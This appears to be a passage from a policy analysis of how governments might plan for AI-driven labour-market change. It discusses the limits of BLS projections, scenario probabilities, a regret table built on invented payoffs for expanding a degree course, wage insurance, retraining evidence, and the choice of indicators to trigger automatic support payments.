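The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) give only one path. They show total employment growing by 3.5% between 2025 and 2035, from 170.3 million to 176.2 million jobs. Computer and mathematical occupations are projected to grow by 7.3%, while office and administrative support is projected to lose about 752,000 jobs, partly because of AI. School students, careers advisers, and state agencies deciding which training to fund all use these figures. Oregon's ten-year projections, for example, build on the bureau's research on AI (Cunningham, *The Jobs Most Likely to Be Affected by Artificial Intelligence in Oregon*, 2026).

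The bureau assumes that technology and productivity will advance as they have in the past. It considered assuming faster growth because of AI, but if productivity rose equally in every industry, it would project more output and the same number of jobs. Employment in particular industries would change only if AI raised productivity more in some than in others, and the bureau has no data to estimate those differences. It also assumes full employment in 2035, so its projections could not show mass unemployment, however capable AI became.

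The bureau says its projections show what would happen under its assumptions and are not forecasts. It also warns that its methods probably wouldn't give reasonable results if technology advanced much faster than in the past, but a student who looks up a single growth rate may never see that warning.

The bureau does adjust its figures for individual occupations to account for new technology when it finds convincing evidence. Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025) describe the results of two earlier decisions in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*. When digital cameras began to replace film, the bureau projected that the number of photographic process workers would fall by 23.6% between 2004 and 2014, from 86,300 to about 66,000. It fell by two thirds, to 28,800. In the 2010s the bureau made no adjustment for self-driving lorries, which proved right, as the number of heavy-truck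 drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023.

In a third case, the bureau expected in 1984 that word processors would reduce demand for typists, but the fall was larger than it had projected, according to *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections*. In both cases of decline, the bureau got the direction right and underestimated the size. Three examples can't establish a general bias, but they suggest that cautious forecasts work well while a technology is slow to arrive but underestimate its effects once it starts to spread.

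The bureau's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* compares its projections for 2014 to 2024 with a simple alternative in which every occupation keeps the same share of total employment. For detailed occupations, the bureau's total error was only about 7% smaller. It correctly projected growth or decline for 86% of occupational groups, but projecting growth for all 22 major groups would have been correct for 18 of them, or 82%. The mix of occupations changed slowly in that decade, so a method based on the past worked fairly well. The evaluation can't show how the method would perform if AI changed the mix quickly.

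The bureau projected that employment of software developers would grow by 17.9% between 2023 and 2033. Machovec and colleagues expected AI to make developers more productive, but thought that cheaper software would lead customers to order more of it. They may be right, but they used information from June 2024, before the first reasoning models. In August 2026 the bureau began grouping occupations by their exposure to AI. Three of the five sources for its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* assume AI no more capable than that of mid-2023, and the bureau warns that low exposure doesn't mean a job is safe.

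### Should scenarios come with probabilities?

Scenarios show planners what to prepare for, but not how much to spend on each possibility. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities because they consider the future of AI too uncertain. The nine experts they interviewed mostly described AI abilities in 2030 that fit the slowing and continuing paths, but all of them thought a wide range was plausible. The Government Office for Science also leaves out likelihoods, and argues that planners can't remove this kind of uncertainty by collecting more data or calculating probabilities.

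This is a good argument when the scenarios are detailed stories. The British framework scores six uncertainties from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations (5⁶), so almost any exact combination is very unlikely. The scenarios can also overlap or turn into one another, so their probabilities wouldn't add up to 100%. And if officials saw that one scenario had a 40% chance, they might prepare only for that one.

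A government that refuses to state probabilities still has to divide its budget according to what it thinks is likely. If it spends nothing on preparing for a slowdown, it is acting as if a slowdown were very unlikely or harmless. Stating a probability at least lets other people challenge it.

Probabilities make more sense for ranges of a measurable quantity. Forecasters could estimate the chance that the longest AI time horizon in mid-2030 will be below 100 hours, between 100 and 1,000, or above 1,000. These ranges don't overlap, and the forecasts can be scored later. But there is little evidence that anyone can make such forecasts well four years ahead. A government can partly avoid this problem by working out how likely a given path of AI progress would have to be to change its decision.

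### Regret from expanding a degree course

Suppose a government is deciding whether to pay for more places on a four-year software engineering course. It can commit to the full expansion, do nothing, or expand in one-year stages and stop if graduates no longer find work. The table shows the net benefit of each choice in millions of dollars, with the regret in brackets. All the payoffs are invented.

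| Choice | AI stalls | Steady progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand the four-year course | 10 (0) | 2 (1) | −8 (8) | 8 |
| Do nothing | 0 (10) | 0 (3) | 0 (0) | 10 |
| Expand in one-year stages | 7 (3) | 3 (0) | −2 (2) | 3 |

Regret is the gap between what a choice yields and what the best choice for that future would have yielded. If AI stalls, full expansion is best and yields 10, so expanding in stages has a regret of 3. If progress is fast, doing nothing is best, and full expansion has a regret of 8. Expanding in stages has the smallest maximum regret, so a government that wanted to limit its worst case would choose it.

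Full expansion could still be the better bet. Let p be the probability of a stall and r the probability of fast progress, which leaves 1 − p − r for steady progress. Full expansion has a higher average payoff than the stages when

p > (1 + 5r) / 4

| Chance of fast progress | Chance of a stall that would justify full expansion |
|---|---|
| 0% | more than 25% |
| 10% | more than 37.5% |
| 20% | more than 50% |
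| 30% | more than 62.5% |
| One third or more | no chance is high enough |

The government doesn't need precise probabilities to use this result. If its advisers disagree about whether the chance of fast progress is 20% or 30%, but none puts the chance of a stall above 40%, they should all prefer the stages. Doing nothing is the best choice only if fast progress is very likely. With no chance of a stall, the chance of fast progress would have to be above 60%.

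The smallest-regret rule ignores probabilities, but it depends heavily on which futures the government includes. Leaving one out can change the decision as much as giving it a probability of zero. For example, if the table left out fast progress, the largest regret would be 1 for full expansion and 3 for the stages, so the rule would favour full expansion.

The rule can also justify paying too much for flexibility. A college that expands in stages may have to hire temporary teachers and rent laboratories. If this cost another $2 million in every future, the stages would yield 5, 1 and −4, and their largest regret would be 5, still well below 8. But if all three futures were equally likely, the stages would yield an average of about $0.7 million and full expansion about $1.3 million. A government should therefore look at average payoffs as well as the worst case, even if it has only rough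 probabilities.

### Policies that start automatically

A government can also pass a law now that takes effect only if a chosen indicator crosses a threshold. This avoids both spending on a problem that may never arrive and waiting for a new law after people have lost their jobs. The law has to specify the indicator, the threshold, what happens when the indicator crosses it, and when the response ends.

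The United States already uses unemployment rates to trigger extra support. Its Extended Benefits programme, created in 1970, adds up to 13 weeks of unemployment benefit in a state where the unemployment rate among insured workers averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years. States can also adopt other triggers, including one based on total unemployment.

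This programme would do little about the clearest effect so far, weaker hiring of young workers, because people who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance. To help them, governments would have to fund something else, such as training places or part of a beginner's wages.

Wage insurance helps people who find new work at lower pay. Under an American scheme, workers aged 50 or over who had lost their jobs to foreign competition received half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone whose pay fell from $48,000 a year to $40,000 would have received $4,000 a year. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified were more likely to find work quickly and earned more in the long run, and the scheme probably paid for itself. Congress let it lapse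 for new applicants in 2022.

Wage insurance doesn't require the government to predict which occupations will survive, because workers choose their new jobs themselves. But it only helps those who find work, so it would suit the British Slow Burn scenario, in which displaced workers often accept large pay cuts, better than Take-Off, in which half of them find nothing. Longer unemployment benefits would help more in Take-Off, but they would become very expensive if the jobs never came back.

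### Does retraining work?

Retraining is the most common answer to job loss, and its record is mixed. In 2018, David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes worldwide. On average, the programmes had almost no effect on employment in the first year, but the effects of training grew over the next two or three years. In a large randomised study of US job centres, access to government-funded training had not clearly raised people's earnings after two and a half years, although one-to-one help from staff had.

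Programmes that train people for particular jobs with local employers have done better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of such programmes and found that they raised earnings by more than a tenth, and that the gains lasted. But these programmes mostly served low-paid workers and selected applicants carefully, so an accountant who loses a well-paid job at 50 may gain much less.

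The delay before retraining helps workers is a particular problem with AI. If training takes a year and its benefits build up over the next two, the occupation must last at least three years for workers to benefit fully. That is a reasonable assumption if AI stalls but a risky one if progress is fast. A government could fund shorter courses or pay only for training linked to a job offer. It could also set aside retraining money now and choose the occupations after the trigger, when it has newer evidence about what employers need.

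### Which indicator should start the payments?

The British labour-market assessment lists six groups of indicators to follow: AI capability, adoption, changes within jobs, effects on different groups of people, the wider economy, and new kinds of work. It gives examples for each but sets no thresholds and attaches no action to any of them. The table compares some possible triggers for action.

| Indicator | When it becomes available | How it could mislead |
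|---|---|---|
| AI time horizon | Often within weeks of a system's release | New test tasks can move it, and it doesn't measure jobs |
| Job adverts in exposed occupations | Within weeks | They also fall when interest rates rise |
| New claims for unemployment benefit | Weekly | They miss people whom employers never hired |
| Employment in exposed occupations | About a year late in the main annual US survey | The result depends on which occupations count |

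Capability measures give the earliest warning, but they are poor triggers for payments. Suppose that in 2025 a government had promised to fund retraining once the best AI system reached a three-hour horizon. In January 2026, METR changed its test tasks, which raised GPT-5's measured horizon from under two and a half hours to about three and a half. That moved GPT-5 past the threshold, although the system had not improved. Even an accurate measurement could have started payments long before many people needed them, since unemployment has stayed low through years of rapid progress.

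Employment figures measure the problem directly, but they arrive late. The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses in roles exposed to AI* reports that employment in 18 exposed occupations fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. Bloomberg Tax carried the same story on 15 May 2026, a year after that period ended. At its recent pace, the time horizon grows tenfold in a year.

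The choice of occupations matters too. One of the 18, medical secretaries, was growing quickly because of demand for healthcare. Employment in the other 17 fell by 1.6%. If the threshold had been a 1% fall, the payments would have started with medical secretaries excluded but not with them included.

Job adverts give a quicker signal, but it can reverse. The British assessment cites a study in which adverts fell further in occupations more exposed to AI. The effect was clear about seven months after ChatGPT's release, but adverts returned to their original level after around 20 months. A two-year retraining programme that started at the first clear fall would have finished after adverts had recovered.

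A government could reduce these problems by using different indicators for different steps. A rise in capability could start cheap preparations, such as updating computer systems and deciding who would qualify for help. Payments would begin only when employment data also showed harm. If the capability measure was wrong, the government would have wasted some staff time but would not have spent money on benefits. The decision to start payments could use weekly claims and monthly payroll records, with the slower annual survey as a later check.

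Any threshold will cause arguments. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the US government send people money automatically when the average unemployment rate over three months rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. In July 2024 unemployment crossed that threshold, but no recession followed, partly because more people had started looking for work. If payments went only to workers displaced by AI, officials would also have to decide whether each employer had cut jobs because of AI, high interest rates or falling sales. Helping anyone who lost work in an affected occupation or region would be simpler, though some of the money would go to people whom AI hadn't harmed.

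The rule for ending payments can fail as well. Extended Benefits generally require unemployment to be higher than in the previous two years, so they can stop when unemployment is still high but no longer rising. This became a problem after the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2010 Congress temporarily let states compare with the previous three years. If AI reduced hiring slowly over a decade, unemployment might never rise fast enough to meet such a condition. A trigger for AI should therefore also work when unemployment stays high, for example by continuing payments until employment in the affected occupations has recovered or most displaced workers have found other jobs.
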